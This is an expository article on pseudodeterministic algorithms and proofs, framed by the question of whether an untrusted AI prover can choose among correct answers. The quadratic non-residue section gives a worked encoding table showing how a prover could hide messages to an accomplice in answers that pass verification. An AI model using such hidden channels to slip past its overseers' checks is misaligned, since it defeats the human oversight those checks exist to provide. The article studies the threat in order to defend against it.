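# Why an honest algorithm's unique output does not constrain a dishonest AI prover

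## Search problems, verifiers and the freedom to choose among valid answers

Some computational problems have one right answer and others have several. The question "Is 91 prime?" has one, while the task "Find a prime between 100 and 200" has 21, and a randomized algorithm may return a different prime on each run. A pseudodeterministic algorithm also makes random choices, but it returns the same correct answer on almost every run.

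That property describes what happens when somebody runs the algorithm as written. An AI system that nobody fully trusts can still choose among valid answers, even if the algorithm has only one output, because the system need not run the algorithm. A stronger notion, the pseudodeterministic proof, does prevent the system from choosing, though only for some problems. Both notions build on a few standard definitions, and on the fact that even a perfect check of correctness does not determine which correct answer the system gives.

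### Search problems and decision problems

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines a search problem as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a valid answer for the input x. Some inputs have no valid answer, some have exactly one and many have an enormous number. An algorithm solves the problem if it finds any valid answer whenever one exists, and the definition does not rank valid answers.

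*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of searching a social network for 300 users who are all friends with one another. The input x is the whole network, and y is a list of 300 users. Checking a list takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Finding a list is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. There may also be many valid lists. A circle of 301 mutual friends, for example, contains 301 groups of 300. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a procedure that guesses a group and then checks it can return different valid groups on different runs.

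A decision problem asks only for a yes or a no. Every search problem has a matching decision problem, namely whether x has any valid answer, and the two can differ in difficulty. Four classes of decision problem come up repeatedly in what follows:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm without randomness solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
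- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, as a list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof.
- BPP contains the problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input.

Fortnow gives a good example of a BPP problem in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The input is a sequence of additions and multiplications that computes a polynomial of moderate degree, and the task is to decide whether that polynomial is identically zero. Evaluating it at random values gives the right answer with high probability.

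Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof either way. If the two classes were equal, anyone who could check an answer in polynomial time could also find one in polynomial time, and would have less reason to ask a more powerful party for help.

### Provers, verifiers and ordinary soundness

Suppose someone wants an answer, cannot find it and asks a party who can. The theory models the two sides as a verifier and a prover. The verifier is a program that its owner trusts. It runs in polynomial time and may use random bits, called its coins. The prover supplies the answer and any proof that goes with it. The prover may have unlimited computing power and any motive, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for an AI system more capable than its users. At the end, the verifier outputs either an answer or a rejection, written ⊥.

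A prover is honest if it follows the prescribed procedure and dishonest if it departs from it in any way. A dishonest prover in this sense might never send a wrong answer.

A proof system for a search problem has to meet two conditions, here with the conventional thresholds:

- Completeness: if x has a valid answer, then with an honest prover the verifier outputs some y with (x, y) in R, with probability at least 2/3 over its coins.
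- Soundness: for every x and every prover, honest or not, the verifier outputs a y with (x, y) outside R with probability at most 1/3.

Soundness covers the case in which x has no valid answer, since any output other than ⊥ would then be wrong. It also holds against provers of unlimited power and cunning. But it limits only the probability of an output outside R. A prover might send the first valid answer it finds, or compare valid answers for a year and send the one that suits it best, and soundness holds either way. We call this condition "ordinary soundness" to distinguish it from canonical soundness, under which the verifier may output only one particular valid answer or ⊥.

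A recent case from mathematics illustrates why better checking does not close the gap. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and made the result public on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose software checks formal proofs mechanically. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is correct, accepted both proofs, and that six different kernels accepted the shorter one.

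Here x is the statement of the theorems and R pairs it with every proof that the kernel accepts, so the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line proof are both valid answers. Running six kernels makes accepting a false theorem less likely, but it doesn't determine which of the many acceptable proofs the solver returns.

### The running example: quadratic non-residues

A smaller search problem lets us count the prover's options exactly. Given an odd prime p, the task is to find a quadratic non-residue modulo p. Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. A number from 1 to p − 1 is a quadratic residue if it is the square of some number modulo p, and a quadratic non-residue if it is not.

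For p = 17, the squares of 1 to 8 leave the remainders 1, 4, 9, 16, 8, 2, 15 and 13. The squares of 9 to 16 repeat these, because 17 − b and b have the same square modulo 17. The valid answers are the eight remaining numbers, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14.

Listing all the squares is hopeless when p has 256 binary digits. Fortunately the verifier can use Euler's criterion, by which a is a non-residue exactly when

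a^((p−1)/2) ≡ −1 (mod p).

Fermat's little theorem gives a^(p−1) ≡ 1 for every a from 1 to p − 1, so a^((p−1)/2) squares to 1 and must be 1 or −1 modulo the prime p. If a is a square, say b², then a^((p−1)/2) equals b^(p−1), which is 1. There are (p − 1)/2 squares, and an equation of degree (p − 1)/2 has at most that many solutions modulo a prime, so only the squares give 1 and all the other numbers give −1.

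Repeated squaring makes the test fast. To test 3 modulo 17, the verifier computes 3² = 9, then 3⁴ ≡ 13, then 3⁸ ≡ 16, which is −1, and accepts. For 2 the same steps give 4, 16 and 1, so the verifier rejects. With a 256-bit prime the test takes at most about 500 multiplications.

This verifier uses no randomness, always accepts an honest prover's valid answer, and cannot be made to accept a wrong one. Yet when p = 17, a prover can make it output any of eight numbers. We can call this room to choose the prover's selection freedom, and measure it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the verifier would accept. For p = 17, that is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For general p, there are (p − 1)/2 non-residues, so the selection freedom is log₂((p − 1)/2) bits, or about 255 bits for a 256-bit prime.

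A prover can put every one of those bits to use. The product of a non-residue and a nonzero square is again a non-residue. So let the prover and some accomplice agree on one non-residue g, say 3. To send the message b, a number from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the prover answers with g·b² modulo p. For p = 17 the code looks like this:

| Message b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
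| Answer 3b² mod 17 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Messages and valid answers correspond one to one, so the verifier always sees a correct non-residue. The accomplice recovers b by dividing the answer by 3 modulo 17 and taking the square root that lies between 1 and 8.

The number of valid answers depends on the verifier's rules as well as on the mathematics. The verifier above should accept only numbers from 1 to p − 1. Without this check, 20, 37 and 54 pass the test just as 3 does, since they all leave the remainder 3 when divided by 17. If p is a 256-bit prime and the verifier allows numbers of up to 512 bits, the prover has about 511 bits of selection freedom instead of about 255.

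Finding a non-residue does not require a powerful prover. Half of the candidates are valid, so picking at random and testing takes two tries on average, although a second run will generally end with a different number, as Gat and Goldwasser (2011) observe in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*. When they wrote, the only known polynomial-time method without randomness relied on an unproved extension of the Riemann hypothesis. *Conditional bounds for the least quadratic non-residue and related problems* (2013) derives from the generalized hypothesis that for every prime p ≥ 5 the smallest non-residue is below (log p)², where log is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis has now been proved, so testing 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn must succeed within about 31,500 candidates for a 256-bit prime. This example is useful because everything in it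 is easy to compute. The search for 300 mutual friends, in which the verifier has little hope of finding an answer alone, is closer to the situations in which somebody would turn to an AI system.

### Why the choice can matter

When an ordinary program solves a search problem, the valid answer it returns usually depends on incidental details of how the program was written. An untrusted AI system may have its own aims and a good idea of how its answer will be used, in which case it may choose a correct answer for effects other than its correctness. It could use the answer to send a message to another program or a later copy of itself, as in the code above, or to influence whatever computation comes next. The Tonelli–Shanks algorithm, a standard method for taking square roots modulo a prime, shows how a choice can determine which valid answer is returned. The algorithm needs a non-residue to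 start from, and when computing a square root of 2 modulo 17, it returns 6 if it starts from 3 and 11 if it starts from 5. Both roots are correct, so whoever chooses the non-residue can choose between them. Richer answers, such as computer programs or long proofs, leave far more room for choice. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 forum post, gives an early warning that an answer can pass every automatic check and still be one that a hostile system selected to do harm.

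One response is to tighten R by adding whatever people care about beyond correctness, so that the verifier checks it too. For example, requiring the non-residue modulo 17 to be prime leaves only 3, 5, 7 and 11, which reduces the prover's choice from three bits to two. But this only deals with harms that somebody has thought of and can express as a test, and a capable system may well find others. Cutting the acceptable answers down to one would remove the choice without anyone having to foresee how the prover might use it. This is the appeal of algorithms that single out one valid answer, the canonical answer, for each input.

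## Pseudodeterministic algorithms and what they promise about honest runs

Gat and Goldwasser introduced pseudodeterministic algorithms in 2011 and called them Bellagio algorithms, after a Las Vegas casino they describe as unique. A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomized algorithm whose answers are always correct. Gat and Goldwasser had in mind people who run the same program in different places, with different random bits, and want the same answer. For example, a group might need a common cryptographic parameter without trusting one another's random choices, or a project might want to compare answers from several volunteers' computers.

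### The definition

Write A(x, r) for the output of a program A on the input x when its coins come up as the string r. Gat and Goldwasser assume that a polynomial-time program can check whether y is a valid answer for x. They then call A a Bellagio algorithm if three conditions hold for every input x:

- The expected running time of A is polynomial in the length of x.
- If x has a valid answer, A outputs anything else with only negligible probability. If x has none, A rejects.
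- Two runs with independent coins r and r′ give different outputs with only negligible probability.

A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c, where n is the length of the input.

The third condition implies that a canonical answer exists, even though it isn't stated in terms of one. Suppose A outputs y with probability q_y. Two independent runs agree with probability Σ q_y², and this sum cannot exceed the largest q_y, because the probabilities add up to 1. So if two runs disagree with probability at most ε, some single output occurs with probability at least 1 − ε.

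*On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 2012) includes the canonical answer in the definition. It requires a function s such that s(x) is valid whenever x has a valid answer, and A outputs s(x) with probability at least 2/3. The lower threshold matters little, because if 400 independent runs vote, the most common output differs from s(x) with probability below one in a billion. Voting works only because honest runs tend to agree. If 400 runs each returned a random non-residue for a 256-bit prime, the numbers would almost certainly all be different, and no answer would win.

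Every probability in both definitions is over the coins of A, a fixed program run exactly as written. In Gat and Goldwasser's version, the first condition averages the running time over r, the second takes x and A as given so that only r decides whether the output is valid, and the third uses r and r′ as two strings of coins for the same program. None of the conditions restricts what another program outputs for x. If somebody replaces A with a different program, or edits the output before passing it on, the definition no longer applies to the result.

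### Lenstra's canonical non-residue

The first non-trivial example that Gat and Goldwasser give comes from work by Hendrik Lenstra and Bart de Smit on standard ways of representing finite fields. Given an odd prime p, Lenstra's method always finds the same quadratic non-residue. It starts from −1 and keeps taking square roots modulo p until it reaches a number that has none. A nonzero number with a square root modulo p has two, b and p − b, and the method always keeps the smaller.

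For p = 17, the starting point −1 is the same as 16. The square roots of 16 are 4 and 13, and the method keeps 4. The roots of 4 are 2 and 15, and it keeps 2. The roots of 2 are 6 and 11, and it keeps 6. Since 6 has no square root modulo 17, the method outputs 6.

Euler's criterion explains why this always ends at a non-residue. Write p − 1 = 2^k·Q with Q odd. After t square roots, squaring the current number a t times leads back to −1, so a^(2^t) ≡ −1. Therefore

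a^((p−1)/2) = (a^(2^t))^(2^(k−1−t)·Q) ≡ (−1)^(2^(k−1−t)·Q) (mod p).

If t is less than k − 1, the exponent on the right is even, so the result is 1 and a has a square root. When t reaches k − 1, the exponent is the odd number Q, so the result is −1 and a is a non-residue. The method therefore takes exactly k − 1 square roots. For p = 17, k is 4 and the method takes three roots. If p ≡ 3 (mod 4), k is 1 and the method returns −1 (that is, p − 1) immediately.

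The method takes the roots with the Tonelli–Shanks algorithm and uses coins only to find the non-residue that algorithm starts from. It uses this non-residue, which depends on the coins, to compute one that doesn't. Keeping the smaller root removes the influence of the starting point, so every honest run for p = 17 outputs 6.

The number 6 is canonical only relative to this method. Always keeping the larger root leads from 16 to 13, then 9, and always ends at 14. Testing 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn always gives 3. Someone who chose freely between the two roots at each of the three steps could reach any of the eight non-residues modulo 17. The rule of keeping the smaller root removes all three bits of choice, provided that whoever runs the method follows it.

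### The first point where a polynomial is non-zero

Another of Gat and Goldwasser's examples is the problem of finding a point where a polynomial f in several variables is not zero, given f in a form that is easy to evaluate. Random values usually work. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma says that if f is a non-zero polynomial of degree d, and each variable gets a random value from a finite set T, then f evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|T|. However, two runs will generally find different points.

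The canonical version, which Gat and Goldwasser credit to Amir Shpilka, looks for the first point in dictionary order where the polynomial is non-zero. It fixes the variables one at a time. It sets the first variable to the first value in T and uses random evaluations to test whether the polynomial in the remaining variables is identically zero. If it is, the algorithm tries the next value; otherwise, it keeps the value and moves on to the next variable.

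Take f(x, y) = x²y − xy, with T = {0, 1, 2, 3}. Setting x = 0 or x = 1 gives the zero polynomial, so the method rejects both values. Setting x = 2 gives 2y, which is not identically zero, so the method keeps x = 2. It then rejects y = 0, accepts y = 1, and returns (2, 1). Randomly sampling the coordinates from T could have returned any of six points.

Unlike Lenstra's method, this one can mistake a non-zero polynomial for zero, because its random evaluations may all land on points where the polynomial vanishes. It always identifies the zero polynomial correctly. If every random evaluation of 2y used y = 0, the method would wrongly discard x = 2, go on to x = 3 and return (3, 1), which is valid but not canonical. With worse luck, it could report that f is identically zero when it isn't.

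More evaluations make both failures arbitrarily unlikely. With 100 variables and degree 100, the method needs at most 10,100 tests. If each test uses 60 random points with coordinates drawn from 200 values, it misses a non-zero polynomial with probability at most 2^−60, so the chance of any miss in the whole run is below 10^−14.

Lenstra required the same output on every run, and Gat and Goldwasser relaxed this to uniqueness with high probability to include methods like the one for polynomials. Goldreich and colleagues consider an intermediate version, in which the algorithm may occasionally stop with an error signal but never outputs a second answer. The differences hardly matter for honest users with good random coins, but they matter more if the coins are bad or somebody selects them. For p = 17, a faithful run of Lenstra's method outputs 6 even if an adversary picks the coins, whereas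 an adversary who picks the coins can change the polynomial method's output from (2, 1) to (3, 1).

### Which search problems have such an algorithm

The polynomial method finds its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which a BPP algorithm can answer. More generally, Gat and Goldwasser proved that a search problem has a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when it reduces, deterministically and in polynomial time, to a decision problem in BPP. A deterministic reduction is a program that uses no randomness and solves the search problem by calling a perfect solver for the decision problem.

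One direction starts from such a reduction. With a perfect solver, the program on input x always makes the same queries, gets the same answers and outputs s(x). We replace the perfect solver with a BPP algorithm. If the program makes at most m queries, we repeat the BPP algorithm often enough that it errs on each with probability at most 1/(3m). Then all the answers are right with probability at least 2/3, and whenever they are, the program still outputs s(x).

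The other direction starts from a pseudodeterministic algorithm A. The decision problem is whether the i-th bit of A(x) equals b with probability at least 2/3. It belongs to BPP because for every x that probability is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so running A once and checking the bit gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. A deterministic program can then assemble s(x) from the answers. For Lenstra's method and p = 17, the output 6 is 00110 in five binary digits, so asking whether each digit in turn is a 1 gives no, no, yes, yes and no.

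The proof needs the decision problem to have a definite answer for every question the program might ask, and many natural randomized methods don't meet this requirement. Suppose the task is to say whether a long string of bits contains mostly 1s or mostly 0s, and either answer is acceptable when the numbers are close. Looking at a few random positions solves this. But *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025) points out that if exactly half of the bits are 1s, sampling outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. A search program that relied on the answer to such a question could take different paths on different runs and finish with different answers.

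Forcing borderline cases to come out consistently can require a lot of communication. The same paper considers gap Hamming distance, in which two parties each hold an n-bit string and must judge whether the strings are close or far apart. To produce a consistent output, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even though the output is a single bit.

In *Complexity theoretic implications of pseudodeterministic algorithms for PPT-search problems*, Goldreich and Tell (2025) consider search problems for which randomized polynomial-time algorithms can both find and check answers. They prove that all of these problems have pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithms exactly when every problem in promise-BPP extends to a problem in BPP. A promise-BPP problem needs a reliable yes or no only on some inputs. Extending it means fixing an answer for every other input while keeping the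 whole problem solvable by a randomized polynomial-time algorithm. Whether this is always possible is the central open question about pseudodeterministic algorithms.

If nobody can check the answers, a problem can have a randomized algorithm but no pseudodeterministic one. Goldreich and colleagues give an example based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For an input x of n bits, a valid answer is any string of 2n bits with complexity above 2n − 7. Fewer than 2^(2n−6) programs have length 2n − 7 or less, so a random 2n-bit string is valid more than 98% of the time. Yet no algorithm, however slow, can return the same valid string on most runs. If one did, a deterministic program could run it on x with every possible sequence of coin flips and print the most common output. That program would contain only x and some fixed code, so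 its length would be n bits plus a constant. For long inputs this is below 2n − 7, so the string it printed would be invalid.

Goldreich and colleagues showed that polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithms can solve some search problem that deterministic polynomial-time algorithms cannot if and only if P and BPP are different. Many complexity theorists expect the two classes to be equal. If they are, every polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm has a deterministic polynomial-time counterpart, although it might be hard to find or slow in practice.

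### Where deterministic algorithms have caught up

For non-residues, the deterministic counterpart now exists. It tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a non-residue, so its canonical answer is the least one. The (log p)² bound on this search relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for the L-function of the rule that assigns 1 to residues and −1 to non-residues. This is a Dirichlet L-function, so the theorems that Rubinstein checked in November 2026 cover it. Gat and Goldwasser cite a bound of roughly p^(1/4) that does not need the hypothesis, but it would have allowed about 2^64 candidates for a 256-bit prime.

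Lenstra's method still illustrates the definition well, but it no longer solves a problem that deterministic algorithms cannot. The situation is similar for finding a generator, a number whose powers run through all of 1 to p − 1 modulo p. Gat and Goldwasser report that, under the same hypothesis, the smallest generator is at most a constant times (log p)⁶, so anyone who can factor p − 1 can find it in polynomial time by testing numbers in order. If p = kq + 1 with q prime and k below about (log p)⁶, Gat and Goldwasser's randomized method is faster than this search and also returns the same generator on every run.

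The polynomial problem has been harder to solve. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-length sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus). This helps with deterministic testing. Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that a polynomial that is hard to compute can be used to build a fixed list of test points that replaces the random ones, and the harder the polynomial, the shorter the list.

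Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) for Anthropic and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI. Both are more than polynomial and less than exponential. With these bounds, the theorem gives a deterministic test that runs in subexponential time for polynomials of moderate degree. This is faster than trying an exponential number of points, but much slower than the randomized test, which runs in polynomial time.

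### Minimum cuts, quantum algorithms and primes

Even where a fast deterministic algorithm exists, a pseudodeterministic one may be faster or simpler. Agarwala and Varma (2025), in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems*, study how to divide a network into two parts so that the links between them have the smallest possible total weight. A network can have many best divisions. A ring of five links of equal weight has ten, one for each pair of links to cut.

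The approach is to adjust the weights slightly so that only one minimum cut remains, and then run any randomized algorithm on the adjusted network. The simplest case fixes two points, s and t, that must be on different sides. Among all the minimum cuts, the adjustment keeps the one with the fewest points on t's side. This cut is unique because if two different minimum cuts tied for the fewest, the points on t's side in both cuts would form the t-side of another minimum cut, with fewer points.

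In a chain s–a–b–t where each link has weight 1, cutting any one link gives a minimum cut, so there are three. Agarwala and Varma's adjustment multiplies the original weights by 5 (one more than the number of points) and then adds a link of weight 1 from s to each other point. The cuts after s, a and b now weigh 8, 7 and 6, so the cut after b is the only minimum. The added links only break ties between cuts that were minimum under the original weights.

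When neither s nor t is given, a similar adjustment gives an algorithm that runs in O(m log³ n log log n) time on a network with n points and m links. The fastest randomized algorithm it builds on takes O(m log² n) time. For this problem, making the answer consistent therefore multiplies the running time by a factor of about log n log log n, but the algorithm is still asymptotically faster than the best deterministic one.

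In other settings, consistency requires far more work. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms*, Hugo Aaronson, Gur and Li (2026) measure this work by the number of input positions an algorithm has to look at. One of their examples is the task of finding the position of a 1 in a string of N bits, at least half of which are 1s. Random sampling needs at most two looks on average. Earlier work had shown that any pseudodeterministic algorithm, quantum or not, needs on the order of √N.

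They also construct a more extreme problem. The input encodes a hidden string of m bits, where each bit is the parity of a long block of the input, and a valid answer is any other string of m bits. A random guess fails with probability only 2^−m. But an algorithm that gives the same valid answer every time needs some information about the hidden string, and even a quantum algorithm must examine a constant fraction of the input to get it. As in the classical case, a search problem has a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic quantum algorithm exactly when it reduces deterministically to a decision problem in BQP, the quantum counterpart of BPP.

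The problem Gat and Goldwasser most wanted solved is finding a canonical prime of a given size. Testing random numbers finds a prime quickly, but a different one each time. Taking the smallest prime above a fixed starting point always gives the same answer, and this is also quick in practice, since primes near 2^256 are about 177 apart on average. But it is hard to prove that the search never takes too long. Even the Riemann hypothesis guarantees only that the gap after N is at most on the order of √N log N, which exceeds 2^128 for 256-bit numbers.

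*Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) gave a subexponential-time algorithm that outputs the same prime with probability 1, but only for infinitely many lengths, which may have long gaps between them. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) showed that a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm can recover infinitely many primes if it is given a short description of each.

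*Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) then removed the need for such a description. For infinitely many n, its polynomial-time algorithm outputs one particular n-bit prime with high probability. The result extends to any property that a polynomial-time program can check and that enough strings have. The restriction to infinitely many lengths still applied when Goldreich and Tell reviewed the result in February 2025. For other lengths, the algorithm does not guarantee that two honest runs will agree.

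## Pseudodeterministic proofs and what they promise against any prover

A pseudodeterministic algorithm gives one answer because everyone who runs it honestly follows the same program. A pseudodeterministic proof places the requirement of a single answer on the verifier, which is the only program its owner controls. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must, with high probability, output the canonical answer or reject. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced these proofs for problems such as finding a large group of mutual friends, where the verifier needs help and many answers may be correct.

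### The definition

A search problem R has a pseudodeterministic proof if there exist a function s and a randomized polynomial-time verifier V that together meet three conditions. The function s picks one valid answer s(x) for every input x that has at least one. The notation (P, V)(x, r) means V's output on input x when it interacts with the prover P and V's coin flips are r.

- Canonical completeness: for every x with a valid answer, there is a prover P such that Pr_r[(P, V)(x, r) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.
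- Canonical soundness: for every x with a valid answer and every prover P′, Pr_r[(P′, V)(x, r) is s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.
- Standard soundness: for every x without a valid answer and every prover P′, Pr_r[(P′, V)(x, r) ≠ ⊥] ≤ 1/3.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the conditions these names in the published version of their paper, and *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) uses the same names.

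Canonical completeness requires only that some prover succeeds, while canonical soundness covers every prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows x, s(x) and the verifier's code. Such a prover lacks only advance knowledge of the verifier's coins, and the probabilities are over those coins alone. A valid answer other than s(x) counts as a failure, just as an invalid answer does, and the total probability of these failures must be at most 1/3. Standard soundness is ordinary soundness for inputs with no valid answer. For inputs that have one, canonical soundness implies ordinary soundness because s(x) is valid.

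The non-residues modulo 17 show why the definition needs both canonical conditions. A verifier that always rejects is canonically sound but useless. With 3 as the canonical answer, a verifier that accepts every non-residue is canonically complete but not canonically sound, because a prover can send 5. A third verifier uses Euler's criterion to check that the number it receives is a non-residue and that every smaller positive number is a residue. It accepts 3 and rejects the other seven non-residues, so the prover's selection freedom falls from three bits to zero. But this verifier could have found 3 without help. Any polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm gives a pseudodeterministic proof in which the verifier runs the algorithm itself and ignores the prover, so the definition becomes interesting when the verifier has no such algorithm.

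The order matters here, because the definition introduces s before the prover. Suppose it instead required that for every deterministic prover there be some valid answer such that the verifier outputs that answer or ⊥. The verifier that accepts every non-residue would meet this requirement, even though the prover chooses its output. It would always output 3 against a prover that always sends 3, and always output 5 against a prover that always sends 5.

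Under the actual definition, V determines s completely. Suppose V met the conditions for two functions that give different answers, y and z, on the same x. Canonical completeness for y means that some prover makes V output y with probability at least 2/3. Canonical soundness for z means that no prover can make V output anything other than z or ⊥ with probability above 1/3. These cannot both be true. The choice of verifier therefore fixes the canonical answer, and the prover cannot change it. Different verifiers for the same problem can have different canonical answers, just as different algorithms can.

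### How repetition shrinks the error

With the thresholds in the definition, a dishonest prover might still get a non-canonical answer accepted one time in three. Vasudevan (2021) explains in the lecture notes *Resources in Interactive Proofs* that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, because repeating a proof can make its error as small as desired.

The simplest case is a proof in which an honest prover always succeeds. The verifier runs it t times with fresh coins and outputs an answer only if every run gives that answer. To force a non-canonical output, the prover has to defeat canonical soundness in all t runs. Its chance in each run is at most 1/3, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so its overall chance is at most 3^−t. For 20 runs, that bound is about one in 3.5 billion.

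If an honest prover succeeds only two-thirds of the time, it would pass a test requiring 20 runs to agree only about once in 3,300 attempts. The verifier should instead output an answer if more than half of m runs give it, and reject otherwise. Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, proves that if each run goes wrong with probability at most 1/2 − δ, the majority goes wrong with probability at most exp(−2δ²m). The theorem concerns proofs that end in acceptance or rejection, but it applies here if we count a run as "accepting" whenever its output is neither s(x) nor ⊥. This works even if the verifier can't recognize such runs, because we use this definition only in the analysis.

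An error of 1/3 means δ = 1/6, so the bound is exp(−m/18), which is 0.4% for 100 runs, about 2 in ten billion for 400 runs, and less than 10^−24 for 1,000 runs. The same bound limits the chance that the vote fails to produce s(x) when the prover is honest. As with algorithms, voting works because the runs have a canonical answer to agree on. Watson notes that without one, repetition generally helps only if there is an efficient way to check an answer (*Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, 2026).

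The verifier can save rounds of communication by carrying out all the runs at the same time, but a dishonest prover can then look at every run before replying in any of them. Goldreich shows that this doesn't break the bound. For any group of runs, the prover's best chance of corrupting all of them is the product of its best chances in each one, because the verifier's coins in different runs are independent and the prover can maximize the product by maximizing each factor separately. A generalized Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, then limits the prover's chance of corrupting a majority of the runs. The argument does not cover proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, because the product rule can fail for them.

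Repetition also matters when users retry after a rejection. Suppose a prover makes the verifier output a non-canonical answer with probability 1/3 and reject otherwise, which canonical soundness allows. If the user retries after every rejection, the first answer they get will always be non-canonical. If each attempt instead takes a vote over 400 runs, the prover's chance of producing a non-canonical answer within a thousand attempts is only about 2 in ten million.

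### Four forms of interaction

Goldwasser and colleagues define four versions of pseudodeterministic proofs, which differ in how the prover and verifier communicate. The versions are named after older classes of proofs for decision problems. In MA and AM, M stands for Merlin, the prover, and A for Arthur, the verifier. The first letter shows who sends the first message.

| Version | Communication | Verifier's coins |
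|---|---|---|
| psdNP | One message from the prover | None |
| psdMA | One message from the prover | Tossed after the message arrives |
| psdAM | A constant number of rounds, which two messages can replace | In the two-message form, sent to the prover first |
| psdIP | Any polynomial number of rounds | Tossed during the exchange |

Each version can handle every problem that the versions above it can.

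The conditions for psdNP involve no probabilities, so there is no error for repetition to reduce. Some message M makes V(x, M) equal to s(x), and every message M′ makes V output either s(x) or ⊥. If x has no valid answer, every message makes V output ⊥. The verifier that accepts only the least non-residue meets these conditions when the prover's message is the number itself.

A psdMA verifier uses random coins r to check the message, and canonical soundness requires that for every message M′, V(x, M′, r) is s(x) or ⊥ with probability at least 2/3. The prover must choose M′ without knowing r. For example, suppose the prover sends a formula for a straight line g and claims that it equals a line f, which the verifier can evaluate at any point. The verifier compares the two at a random whole number from 0 to 100. Different lines meet at most at one point, so a false g passes with probability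 at most 1/101. A prover that knew the point beforehand could always pass by sending a different line that meets f there.

In the two-message form of psdAM, the prover does see the coins first. The verifier sends r, the prover replies with z, and the conditions become:

Pr_r[there is a z with V(x, r, z) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3

Pr_r[for every z, V(x, r, z) is s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

The words "for every z" are now inside the probability, so for at least two-thirds of the coin strings, there must be no reply that produces a non-canonical answer.

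Vasudevan shows how to turn an MA proof into an AM proof, and the method also works for canonical answers. If the prover's message has b bits, the verifier sends 100b independent coin strings, and the prover replies with a single message, which the verifier checks against all the strings. The verifier outputs an answer only if most of the strings give it. Any particular message produces a non-canonical majority with probability at most exp(−100b/18). There are 2^b possible messages, so the probability that any of them does this is at most 2^b · exp(−100b/18), which is below 1%. Even a prover that has seen all the coins will therefore almost certainly have no message that produces a non-canonical answer.

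A related argument, published by Babai and Moran in 1988, reduces any constant number of messages to two. Each step multiplies the communication by roughly the length of a message, so the method does not extend to a polynomial number of rounds. Some proofs rely on the verifier keeping its coins secret. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that such proofs for decision problems can be converted to use public coins, and Goldwasser and colleagues extended the result to pseudodeterministic proofs with a constant number of rounds. The converted proof may require a much more powerful prover.

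Repetition can even remove the need to toss new coins for each input. For 256-bit inputs, running 3,300 copies of a two-message proof in parallel makes the error so small that more than 99% of coin strings each work for all 2^256 inputs. If the verifier receives one of these strings in advance, even a prover that knows the string cannot make it output a non-canonical answer. Goldwasser and colleagues use this argument to show that any problem in psdAM has a psdNP proof if the verifier gets one suitable string for each input length.

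Every search problem whose answers a polynomial-time program can check has a pseudodeterministic proof with polynomially many rounds. But the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, are unlikely to have one with only a constant number of rounds.

### Single outputs and single solutions

In ordinary NP search, such as the search for 300 mutual friends, the verifier may accept two messages that carry different answers. In psdNP, all accepted messages must lead to the same answer. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) describes an older version of this distinction, between multivalued and single-valued NP functions, which Book, Long and Selman introduced in 1984. In both versions, many messages may lead to the one permitted output. Unambiguous interactive proofs are stricter because they leave the prover only one successful strategy.

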